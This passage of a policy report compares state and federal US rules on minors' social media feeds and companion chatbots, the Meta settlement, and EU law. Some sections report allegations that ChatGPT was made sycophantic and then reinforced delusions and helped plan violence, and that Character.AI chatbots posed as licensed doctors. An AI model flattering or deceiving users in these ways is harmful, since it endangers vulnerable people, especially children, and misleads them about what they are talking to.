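California's feed rules are still clearly stricter for younger teenagers. Meta is not allowed to show a 14-year-old there a personalised feed at all. A 14-year-old in Ohio will be able to choose a feed that is not personalised, but has to know about the option and want it, and few people change settings that make an app less entertaining.

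The settlement's main weakness is that it binds only one company. YouTube reaches 90% of American teenagers, TikTok 68% and Instagram 63%, according to Pew Research Center figures in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 1709. A teenager who runs out of time on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta (2026) made this point when it urged both rivals to adopt the same measures.

The states included terms in the deal to address this problem. If TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour and the night block extends to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. News From The States reports that Meta will pay about 70% of the money, or $12.7 billion, whatever the other two companies do, and the remaining $5.3 billion only if both agree to one-hour limits, a night mode and age checks. Those sums add up to $18 billion, so they appear to include Texas.

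Meta would owe billions more if its rivals did what it asks. It may still want them to, since a limit that applies only to Instagram sends teenagers to its competitors. The states have a financial motive to press TikTok and YouTube, as California alone would receive $2.1 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, called the settlement "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. He has a point about the money: spread over ten years, the $17.1 billion comes to $1.71 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The product changes may matter more to the company, because they reduce the hours in which it can show teenagers ads. They are also less vulnerable to legal challenge than the state laws, because Meta agreed to them and would still be bound by them if a court struck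 down AB 1709.

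## How do other states regulate chatbots used by minors?

On 28 October 2026, seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 1119, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a chatbot law that is stricter on several points. It prohibits 12 features for users under 18, and parents cannot switch them back on. Other states' laws are mostly less strict. They require companies to remind users that they are talking to AI, respond when someone mentions suicide, and keep sexual material away from minors.

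Counts of these laws differ. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) listed 11 states in June, including California and New York, and Hawaii followed in the summer. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), from the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, lists 15, including narrower laws in Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. Maine's law only requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Utah's HB 452 deals with mental health chatbots. A broader Utah bill, which would have required hourly break reminders for minors, stalled.

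### What most of the laws demand

The table leaves out the three narrower laws. Its last column shows how many of 19 types of provision each bill contains, according to Gluck and Fryc. These types include audits, age checks and limits on advertising.

| State | Bill | Reminder that the user is talking to AI | Types of provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1119 | Periodically, for minors | 15 |
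| Georgia | SB 540 | Every three hours; hourly for minors, according to Gluck and Fryc | 9 |
| Colorado | HB 1263 | Every three hours | 8 |
| Hawaii | SB 3001 | Hourly for minors | 8 |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | 7 |
| Idaho | SB 1297 | Every three hours for minors | 7 |
| Nebraska | LB 525 | Every three hours for minors | 7 |
| Iowa | SF 2417 | Every three hours | 6 |
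| New York | S 9051 | Every three hours, under a separate 2025 law | 6 |
| Oregon | SB 1546 | Every three hours for minors | 6 |
| Washington | HB 2225 | Every three hours for adults, hourly for minors | 6 |
| Rhode Island | SB 2195 | Every three hours | 3 |

SB 1119 has by far the highest count, although Gluck and Fryc scored a version that legislators later trimmed. The count measures only breadth. New York's new law, for example, scores lower than Idaho's but restricts chatbots far more severely.

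California is behind at least three other states on reminders. Those states require an hourly notice for minors, which is more exact than the periodic notice SB 1119 requires.

Every law surveyed in MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm, with a referral to a service such as the 988 crisis line. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocol to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington include self-harm connected with eating disorders.

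Most of the laws also require companies to take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from producing sexual content for minors, simulating romance with them, manipulating them emotionally or claiming to be human. The laws differ on when these protections apply. Some states make companies check ages. Others protect a user only when the company knows, or should reasonably believe, that the user is a minor, and a few apply the limits to everyone so that nobody has to prove their age. SB 1119 requires audits and daily time limits, which MultiState's summary of the laws' common features doesn't mention.

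Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee have separate laws that restrict AI in mental health care for patients of any age, according to the law firm Dechert (2026). In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed a companion chatbot bill in June. *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker by the advocacy group Public Citizen, had rated the bill as protecting minors only from extreme harms. Public Citizen promotes its own model bill. The tracker gave SB 243, California's 2025 chatbot law, the same rating as the Arizona bill, and rated SB 1119 higher, as also protecting minors from manipulative features.

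### New York's twelve prohibitions

The text of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), makes it unlawful to give a minor a chatbot with any of these features:

1. Suggesting that it is a human or living character, real or fictional, or that it feels human emotions.
2. Implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over the user.
3. Presenting its output as personal opinion, or making emotional appeals.
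4. Flattery or sycophancy.
5. Raising the user's emotions unprompted, beyond a direct response to what the user wrote.
6. Using what the user disclosed about health or personal matters more than 12 hours earlier, or in any earlier session.
7. Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature.
8. Any other design that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the state's Attorney General adds it by regulation.
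9. Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
10. Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help.
11. Putting engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails.
12. Producing or facilitating sexually explicit material.

Much of this list overlaps with SB 1119's 14 kinds of output, but SB 1119 requires only "reasonable measures", whereas New York prohibits a design feature that produces such output "at any point" in an interaction. A company could still argue that one stray compliment is not a design feature, and a court would have to decide.

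Several items cover harmless conversation if read literally. A chatbot that tells a 16-year-old "I think your second draft is stronger" has arguably offered a personal opinion. A history app in which Abraham Lincoln answers questions presents a human character. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Gluck considers the prohibitions broadly worded and finds it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Much of California's first design code also failed in court because its wording was vague.

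New York's sixth prohibition, the memory rule, could backfire because, unlike SB 1119, it has no exemption for memory that keeps a child safe. On its face, it prevents a chatbot from using the fact that a child mentioned suicide the night before, a case where memory might matter most. The law leaves the state's 2025 self-harm protocol in place, so the chatbot must still refer the child to a crisis service if the child raises the subject again.

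New York's age check is also stricter than California's device signal. A company may offer the 12 features only to users it has determined to be adults. Until the Attorney General's rules are in effect, a user's own statement of age counts only if the user claims to be a minor. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the data immediately after the check.

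The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill defined a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18, yet in practice made companies check everyone's age. The final text has the same structure. The council also warned that students from poorer families, who may use AI in place of a private tutor, would lose most if companies withdrew their products. Companies can instead offer minors a plainer assistant, though they would have to build one that does not express opinions.

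### Rival claims to be the strongest

James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which had also backed California's package, called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country", according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Assemblymember Alex Bores, who carried the bill, made a similar claim. In a 10 September announcement that LaCasse links to, Newsom's office had already called California's chatbot and social media laws the strongest in the nation.

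Gluck told LaCasse that California's and New York's chatbot laws are the most comprehensive so far. California requires companies to assess risks, test their products, submit to audits and give parents controls. New York relies on prohibitions and is stricter about what a chatbot may say to a child. A company could satisfy every procedural duty in California's SB 1119 and still break New York's law by offering a chatbot that acts as a friend.

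### Has any state barred minors from companion chatbots?

No state appears to have banned minors from using companion chatbots altogether. Hochul said at the signing that minors would no longer have access to chatbots that pretend to be their friends, boyfriends or girlfriends. That is fairly accurate for chatbots sold as companions, because the law removes most of what makes them companions. But a 12-year-old in New York may still use a chatbot that has none of the 12 features, with no time limit.

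New York passed a second law, the Safe by Design Act, with its 2026 budget. It covers social media, gaming and messaging services. According to Ungovr, these services must turn off AI companion features by default for users they know are minors. California has no equivalent, since SB 1119 leaves the chatbot on unless a parent blocks it.

California has put a four-year moratorium on toys with companion chatbots. New York's legislature passed a five-year moratorium in June, MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reported. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it.

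### Which products count as companion chatbots

A strict rule does little for a child whose chatbot falls outside the law's definition. MultiState found that most of the laws define a companion chatbot as one designed to simulate a continuing human-like relationship, remember the user and keep up a conversation about the user's life. Several states add that it must ask personal or emotional questions unprompted. California's definition is based on the chatbot's capabilities instead. Washington's definition is similar to California's, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

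New York's 2026 law is broader than any of these. It covers any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses".

| Product | California's SB 1119 | New York's 2026 law | Typical law elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Probably covered | Covered | Often exempt, as a virtual assistant or productivity tool |
| App with invented characters | Covered | Covered | Covered |
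| Character in a video game | Exempt if it can talk only about the game | Covered if it runs on generative AI and converses freely | Exempt |
| Customer service bot | Exempt | Exempt only if it cannot discuss anything else | Exempt |

The first row matters most, because the best-known cases of harm involve ChatGPT as well as specialist companion apps. The typical exemption depends on a product's primary purpose, so a company could argue that its general assistant falls outside the law even if a teenager talks to it every night for companionship.

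New York's 2026 chatbot law has no exemption for games, so a wizard in a fantasy game who chats freely and complains of being tired may count as an unsafe feature for a 15-year-old. The state's Safe by Design Act does exempt game characters that stay strictly within the fiction and do not draw players into talking about their real lives (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1539*).

The last row is a concern for shops and banks that license a chatbot from another company. In New York, a help-page chatbot loses its exemption if it will also discuss a customer's divorce. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that such businesses may not fully know what their chatbots can do.

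### Penalties and start dates

| Law | Users protected | Main duties | Maximum public penalty | Can a family sue under it? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1119 | Under 18 | Limits on output, default settings, risk assessments, audits | $5,000 per child for a negligent violation, $15,000 for an intentional one | Yes, for actual harm | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
| New York's 2026 law | Under 18 | 12 prohibited features, age checks | $25,000 per violation | No | 1 January 2027 |
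| New York's 2025 law | All ages | Self-harm protocol, notice every three hours | $15,000 per day | No | 5 November 2025 |

If a company committed one violation against each of 10,000 children, it could owe up to $250 million in New York. In California, the maximum would be $50 million for negligent violations and $150 million for intentional ones. New York's penalty does not depend on negligence or intent. A court can also order a company to give up its profits and to destroy unlawfully obtained data, along with any algorithm trained on it. A company whose main asset is a model could lose more from a destruction order than from the fine.

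Families have fewer legal options in New York than in California. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* confirms that New York's 2025 law gives families no right to sue, and the state's 2026 law also leaves enforcement to the Attorney General.

New chatbot laws in New York, Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. California removes its old chatbot rules for minors on the same day, but most of its new ones begin six months later. For the first half of 2027, children in Oregon and Washington will therefore have more specific protection from chatbots than children in California.

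### One app in three states

Suppose that in August 2027 a 14-year-old spends her evenings talking to Mia, an invented character on an app that poses as a girl of the same age. The company knows that the user is 14.

In California, the company can keep offering Mia to the girl if it makes changes. It must take reasonable measures to stop the character from claiming to be human, to have feelings or to share a special bond with her. Their conversations are limited to two hours a day, and Mia's memory of them is erased by the next evening, unless a parent with a linked account changes those settings. If a violation of these rules causes the girl serious harm, her family can sue.

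In New York, the company has to withdraw Mia because the law prohibits fictional human characters, and the girl's parents cannot consent for her. She could instead use a plain assistant, with no daily limit. The assistant could remember which algebra problems she found hard last week, but not that she had quarrelled with her mother.

Washington's law would require the least change. The app would have to remind the girl every hour that she is talking to AI, and its crisis protocol would have to cover eating disorders as well as suicide. Gluck and Fryc also report that the law restricts sycophancy. Mia could otherwise continue as before, within the usual limits on sexual and manipulative content.

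If the girl said she was 19 when she set up her phone, an app in California that relies on the phone's age signal would treat her as an adult. New York would not let the company rely on the age she gave.

### Enforcement and court challenges

States have so far sued chatbot companies mainly under older laws. Kentucky was the first to sue, in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). It accused Character Technologies, which runs the app Character.AI, of leading children to self-harm. Kentucky is not among the 15 states with chatbot laws, and its claims rest on consumer protection, data breach and privacy laws, the last of which took effect eight days before the suit, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

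Pennsylvania sued the same company in May over chatbots that posed as licensed doctors. Associated Press' *Pennsylvania sues AI company* (2026) reports that the state asked a court to stop the "unlawful practice of medicine and surgery".

In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued, in eight separate state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. OpenAI replied that its protections for younger users are ahead of many competitors' and that it would keep adding safeguards.

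Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reports that all eight states sued under consumer protection statutes, and that only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska had passed chatbot laws. A state can therefore still pressure a company without a chatbot law. But such suits are slow. States sued Meta in 2023 and settled in August 2026. The suits also depend on proving that a company deceived or mistreated consumers, whereas a chatbot law can set the required conduct in advance.

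The reminders that most chatbot laws require may help companies in court. Dechert reports that Character Technologies has argued that users have no good reason to trust what its chatbot tells them once the company has warned them that the conversation is made up. A New York bill on professional advice from chatbots, which passed the state Senate in May, would stop companies from using such a notice to escape liability under the bill.

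Nobody seems to have challenged a state chatbot law in court yet. The closest case is NetChoice's suit to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, the state's 2024 law on addictive feeds. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reported the suit in November. New York's chatbot law uses that act's rules on age checks. If a court blocked those rules, chatbot companies would still have to check ages, because the chatbot law has its own standard for any period when the act's rules are not in effect.

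## What has Congress proposed, and could it override state laws?

On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a large package on children's online safety, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act. It would set national rules for social media, games and chatbots but let states keep stricter ones, so it would not override most of what Newsom signed in September. A Senate committee advanced four rival or narrower bills on 5 August, but the full Senate does not appear to have voted on them.

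The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after AB 1709 takes effect. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. A separate federal effort to override state AI laws is the larger threat to California's chatbot law.

### Existing federal law and the pending bills

The main federal law on children's use of the internet is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998. If a service is aimed at children under 13, or its operator knows a user is under 13, the operator must get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. COPPA does not protect teenagers, and it has no rules on feeds, autoplay or what a chatbot may tell a child.

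COPPA 2.0, an update to federal privacy law, would extend its protections to teenagers. The Senate unanimously approved its version. The Washington Times (2026) reported that this version would ban advertising targeted at minors and let families delete the data that platforms have collected. California's chatbot law bans advertising based on tracking, but only in chatbots. COPPA 2.0 has no ban on personalised feeds like California's. The House put a different version into the KIDS Act.

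| Bill | Last reported step | Where it would go further than California |
|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act | Passed the House, 29 June 2026 | Yearly audits of social media platforms |
| COPPA 2.0 | Passed the Senate; the House has its own version | No targeted advertising to minors on any covered service |
| Kids Online Safety Act (Senate version) | Through committee, 5 August 2026 | A duty of care in design that names harms such as eating disorders |
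| CHATBOT Act | Through committee, 5 August 2026 | A parent's consent before a teenager opens a chatbot account |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Through committee, 5 August 2026 | No advertising to minors in chatbots |
| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | Through committee, 5 August 2026 | Nowhere; it orders a study and a plan |

Two older bills would each be stricter than California on one point. As introduced in 2025, the Kids Off Social Media Act would ban accounts for children under 13 and bar platforms from using personal data to recommend posts to anyone under 17, a year older than AB 1709's limit. The App Store Accountability Act would require app stores nationwide to check ages and get parental consent, as Utah and Texas do. The Senate committee advanced neither bill in August.

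### What the KIDS Act would change for a teenager

House leaders brought the KIDS Act to the floor under a fast-track procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. It passed by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), with 11 more votes than it needed.

The passed text, in the Congressional Record (2026), treats anyone under 17 as a minor. Social media platforms would have to give minors controls over messages from other users, location sharing, personalised recommendations, and design features that encourage compulsive use. Each control would have to start at its most protective setting. The natural reading is that a minor's feed would start out without personalisation. The sponsor's summary, the Office of Rep. Guthrie's *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, also says the bill would stop platforms from making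 personalised feeds the default.

California's rules on personalised feeds are stricter at every age from 15 to 17:

| User's age | KIDS Act | California from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Off by default, but the user can turn it on | Banned |
| 16 | Off by default, but the user can turn it on | Needs a parent's consent |
| 17 | No rule | Needs a parent's consent |

Under the federal bill, parents could manage these settings only for children under 13. The parents of a 15-year-old could see her settings and limit her time and spending, but could not stop her from switching the personalised feed back on.

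The bill's list of design features is longer than AB 1709's and includes infinite scrolling, notifications, rewards for frequent use and filters that alter a person's appearance. But the control over these features applies only if they encourage "compulsive usage", which the bill defines as persistent, repetitive use that substantially limits a major life activity. A platform could argue that its autoplay doesn't encourage such use. AB 1709 leaves less room for that argument because it names autoplay explicitly.

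On several other points the federal bill asks for more than AB 1709:

- Its controls also protect people who visit a platform without an account, a group that AB 1709 may not cover.
- Teenagers could approve or refuse a stranger's first message before any conversation began. AB 1709 exempts direct messages.
- Platforms would have to answer reports of harm to a minor within 10 days, or faster in an emergency.
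- An independent auditor would examine each platform every year. The platform would have to publish how many minors use it, how long they spend on it and how often they use the safeguards.

The audit figures could be valuable because they would show whether teenagers and parents use the controls at all. California's SB 976 also requires platforms to disclose each year how many minors use them and how many of those minors have the law's controls switched on, but courts have restricted enforcement of that requirement.

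The House bill does not require social media platforms to check ages. Its main duties apply when a platform knows, or should have known, that a user is a minor. Joe Mullin of EFF, quoted by Roll Call, predicted that platforms would collect identity documents or scan faces anyway. EFF raised the same objection to AB 1709. In California, the device's age signal would often determine whether a platform should have known that a user was a minor. The bill is stricter about pornography. Sites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors would have to check ages and could not rely on a user's own statement.

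### The Senate's duty of care

The two chambers disagree most about how much responsibility a platform should bear. The House bill would require "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and other products that are illegal for minors, and financial deception. It expressly imposes no duty of care. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to use reasonable care, when creating any design feature, to prevent and reduce certain harms to minors, including eating disorders, depression and anxiety.

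A platform could satisfy the House rule by writing and enforcing a sensible policy, even if its recommendations worsened a girl's eating disorder. Under the Senate rule, it would have to justify the design of its recommendations. The closest California rule is in AB 2246, the new design code, which requires reasonable steps against severe psychological harm but does not require a platform to rank posts in a particular way.

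In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, committee chair Senator Ted Cruz said that KOSA covers social media, online games, messaging apps and video streaming. He did not mention an outright ban on personalised feeds or fixed damages like those AB 2 gives to injured children.

KOSA has 75 cosponsors, and the Senate passed a version of it by 91 votes to 3 in the previous Congress, but the House and Senate have not agreed on a text. A week before the House vote, Senator Richard Blumenthal, one of KOSA's two lead sponsors, called the House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

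### Would any federal bill bar minors from companion chatbots?

The GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and forbid them to offer AI companions to anyone under 18. Neither California nor New York goes that far. The GUARD Act was not among the bills that the Commerce Committee advanced in August. The chatbot bills that did advance would let minors keep using chatbots under conditions.

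The House package requires the least. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, sets out the package's chatbot rules in full, and the passed bill keeps the same section headings. Under the draft, a chatbot could not falsely tell a minor that it was a licensed professional. It would have to disclose that it was an AI system at the start of the first conversation and whenever the minor asked. If the minor raised suicide, it would have to provide crisis line details. Companies would also need policies to suggest a break after three hours of continuous use and to deal with sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs.

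SB 1119 goes much further. It restricts flattery, simulated romance and emotional dependence, requires time limits, risk assessments and audits, and gives injured families a right to sue. Roll Call reported that the House bill also requires parental controls for chatbots, but the chatbot title in the June draft includes no such requirement.

The CHATBOT Act, which Cruz introduced with Senators Brian Schatz, Adam Schiff and John Curtis, is tougher than SB 1119 in two respects. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, which California doesn't require. When a company refers a suicidal child to crisis services, it would also have to notify parents who have a linked family account. California requires only that the company connect the child to a crisis line. SB 1119 also requires audits and daily time limits, but Cruz's summary of his bill mentions neither.

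Senator Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban all advertising to minors in chatbots, while SB 1119 allows advertisements based on what a child asks for in the current session. The federal bill would also limit how long a chatbot may keep and use its memory of a minor's conversations. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) reports that the bill lost its private right of action in committee. Families would therefore have less power to enforce it than to enforce SB 1119.

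Members of Congress have proposed several more chatbot bills:

- The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), by Curtis and Schiff, looks most like SB 1119. It combines safe design, parental settings, independent audits and a ban on targeted advertising, and it uses an age signal that shows whether someone is 18.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026) addresses claims that a chatbot is sentient, statements that simulate emotional dependence, and romantic role-play.
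- Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced a bill in July that would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

On toys, California's four-year moratorium goes far beyond the federal bill, which calls for a National Academies study of the risks and a plan from two agencies.

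### How a federal law overrides a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which is called preemption. Congress can decide how far preemption goes, and a bill's wording on that point may matter more to California than all of the bill's safety rules.

A federal minimum, or floor, lets states set stricter rules. The federal minimum wage works this way, so an employer in a state with a higher minimum has to pay the higher one. A federal rule can instead replace state rules on the same subject, including stricter ones. Companies then follow a single standard, and a state that wants more protection has to persuade Congress.

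Early drafts of the KIDS Act took the second approach, according to Children and Screens' *Policy Update July 2026* (2026). Mondaq, a legal news service, reported that 44 attorneys general objected to the House bill because it would override state consumer protection and privacy laws across several subjects. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee, then agreed on new wording with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat. Under the June draft, federal provisions override a state law "only to the extent that such law, rule, or regulation conflicts" with them. The draft also preserves state laws that give minors greater protection.

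The House moved these clauses into a single section before the vote. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) describes the result as a federal floor. The bill would override a state law if a company could not obey both, or if the state law obstructed Congress's goals. For example, a state law that barred gaming platforms from limiting any user's spending would probably be overridden, because the federal bill requires such limits. A state law that gave parents additional controls could remain in force.

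### California's laws under the House bill

A platform could comply with both AB 1709 and the KIDS Act by giving a 15-year-old an account without a personalised feed or autoplay and adding the federal controls on messages and location. To escape AB 1709, a platform would therefore have to argue that the state was obstructing Congress's purpose. It might say that Congress wanted teenagers to choose their own feeds, since the bill gives them a switch. It might also repeat Meta's point that personalisation helps to deliver age-appropriate posts, and deny that a ban protects minors at all. Both arguments look weak because the bill has a clause that lets states go further. Pallone also told the House that the clause's wording was meant to let states "pass and enforce stronger state laws", and a court might consult that statement if it found the text unclear.

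AB 2 looks even less likely to be overridden. It raises the damages for carelessness under California's ordinary injury law, and the Congressional Research Service says that the KIDS Act expressly preserves state product liability law and tort law (which lets people sue over wrongs such as negligence). Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at Catholic University, warned that social media companies would use the KIDS Act to defend themselves in court. Preserving state tort law addresses much of that concern, but a company that met every federal requirement could still tell a jury that it had behaved reasonably, and a family suing under AB 2 has to prove that it did not.

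SB 1119 would also remain in force. The federal break reminder comes after three hours of continuous use, while California's default ends a session after one hour, so a company that follows California's rule would rarely have to send the federal reminder. The other federal chatbot requirements are compatible with California's longer list of duties, so companies would mostly add a few disclosures to what SB 1119 already requires.

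### The separate effort to override state AI laws

The KIDS Act's protection for state laws might not help if Congress passed another law that overrode state rules on AI. Several people with influence over the children's bills want such a law. Children and Screens reported that Cruz favours broad preemption of state AI laws, and that Senator Marsha Blackburn, KOSA's other lead sponsor, was negotiating with the White House about preemption. *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, describes the expected White House support for the House package as possibly part of an exchange for later support on AI preemption. If so, securing a federal minimum for children's safety could leave state AI laws more vulnerable to being overridden.

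In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but not state child safety protections. That exception applies to the proposed law and does not mention the task force's lawsuits. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so SB 1119 remains valid unless Congress overrides it or a court invalidates it.

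Four days after Newsom signed California's package, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft bill by Senate negotiators that Reuters had reported. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, had been circulating its own AI bill in Congress, which would also override some state laws. Politico published that bill in October. Anthropic later said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and would change, so the bill's effect on child safety laws is unsettled.

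The effect of any such bill on California would depend on how the bill defines AI laws and child safety. The table shows the likely results. The last two columns describe hypothetical wordings, not the text of either draft.

| California law | KIDS Act | An override of all state AI laws | The same override, except for child safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1709 | Survives | Depends on the definition of AI | Survives |
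| AB 2 | Survives | Probably survives, because it regulates carelessness in general | Survives |
| SB 1119 | Survives | Falls | Survives |

It is less clear whether a federal override of state AI laws would cover AB 1709. Its ban on addictive feeds applies whether or not the software is AI, and most people think of it as a social media law. But the KIDS Act uses a definition of AI from a 2020 federal statute that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that picks videos for a 15-year-old does that. If Congress used the same definition in a broad override with no exception for children, platforms could argue that it also overrode California's feed rules.

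An override limited to safety testing of the most powerful models would be much less of a problem for SB 1119, which covers how chatbots treat children. A small companion app can violate that law even if its AI is far from the most advanced.

### One national rule or fifty?

Separate state laws are difficult for companies that operate nationwide. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, argues that nearly 100 state chatbot bills could produce a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children well. For instance, New York will prohibit invented human characters that California allows with limits, so the same app may need two versions. A large company can afford that more easily than a startup can. If companies instead apply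 the strictest state's rules everywhere, that state's legislature in effect decides for families in other states, who can't vote for its members.

A national rule would also help children whose states have done nothing. The longest count of chatbot laws lists only 15 states, and some of those laws do little more than require a notice. This is a good reason to set a federal minimum, but not to stop California from going further. The argument about compliance costs does support replacing state laws, because a federal minimum alone would leave companies with a patchwork of state rules. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) warned companies not to assume that the KIDS Act would create a single national standard.

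Supporters of state action point to how slowly Congress moves. Its main law on children's online privacy dates from 1998, before social media, while states passed most of their chatbot laws within about a year. PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described states as filling a gap that Congress had left. States can also correct mistakes sooner. California replaced its 2025 rules on chatbots and minors after one year, though this left a six-month gap. A weak federal rule that displaced state laws, however, might stay in place for decades.

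Before the June compromise, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation argued against restricting the states in *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (2026). The compromise met much of that objection, yet the group still hosted a briefing against the bill on the day of the vote. By then the dispute had largely shifted to the bill's lack of a duty of care. Pallone answered that states could impose such a duty themselves, but children in states that don't would have only the weaker federal rule.

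## How do the rules of the EU and Canada compare?

Current EU law gives platforms a general duty to keep minors safe and leaves regulators to decide what that means in practice, whereas California's AB 1709 bans two named features. A week after Newsom signed California's package, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a proposal that would go well beyond AB 1709. The proposed EU KIDS Act would stop children under 15 from opening their own social media accounts and end feeds based on tracking for everyone under 18. It is unrelated to the KIDS Act that the US House of Representatives passed in June. Canada's closest counterpart is Bill C-63 of 2024, which lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law.

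### What the Digital Services Act requires now

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Under Article 28, which has applied since 2024, any platform that minors can use must take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). Micro and small enterprises are exempt. The act also bans showing minors advertisements based on profiling. AB 1709 has no rule on advertising, and SB 1119 restricts it only in chatbots.

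Article 28 does not specify whether a platform may autoplay videos for a 15-year-old, so in July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines. They recommend making minors' accounts private by default, adjusting content recommendations to reduce minors' exposure to harmful material, and switching off by default features that can contribute to excessive use. The guidelines are not legally binding (Stephan Dreyer, *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*), so a platform may try to meet its duty under Article 28 in another way.

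The guidelines also allow some personalisation. In a reply to the European Parliament, the European Commission (2026) quoted the guidelines' advice that recommendations should not rely on behavioural data that captures "all or most of the minor's activities on the platform". A platform could follow that advice and still choose a 14-year-old's videos using part of her viewing history, which AB 1709 would not allow it to use at all.

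Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services pose to minors, and offer every user at least one feed that does not use profiling. The Commission supervises these platforms, while national authorities oversee most others. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission has used these powers against the kind of design that AB 1709 bans. Early in 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and recommendations breached the DSA. AB 1709 covers autoplay and most personalised recommendations, but California's Attorney General would have to add infinite scroll and push notifications. A general duty can therefore cover more features than a list, but enforcing it is slower and less certain, because the company can reply to a preliminary finding, which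 does not settle the case. In April 2026 the Commission also made a preliminary finding against Meta for doing too little about children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook.

The DSA sets no fixed minimum age for social media. Leersen and Van Hoboken (2026), who study the law of online platforms, read it as setting a minimum age that depends on the service's risk. They also read it as requiring platforms to enforce the minimum age of 13 in their own terms of service. Users between 13 and 16 may need a parent's consent under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

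### Manipulative chatbots under the AI Act

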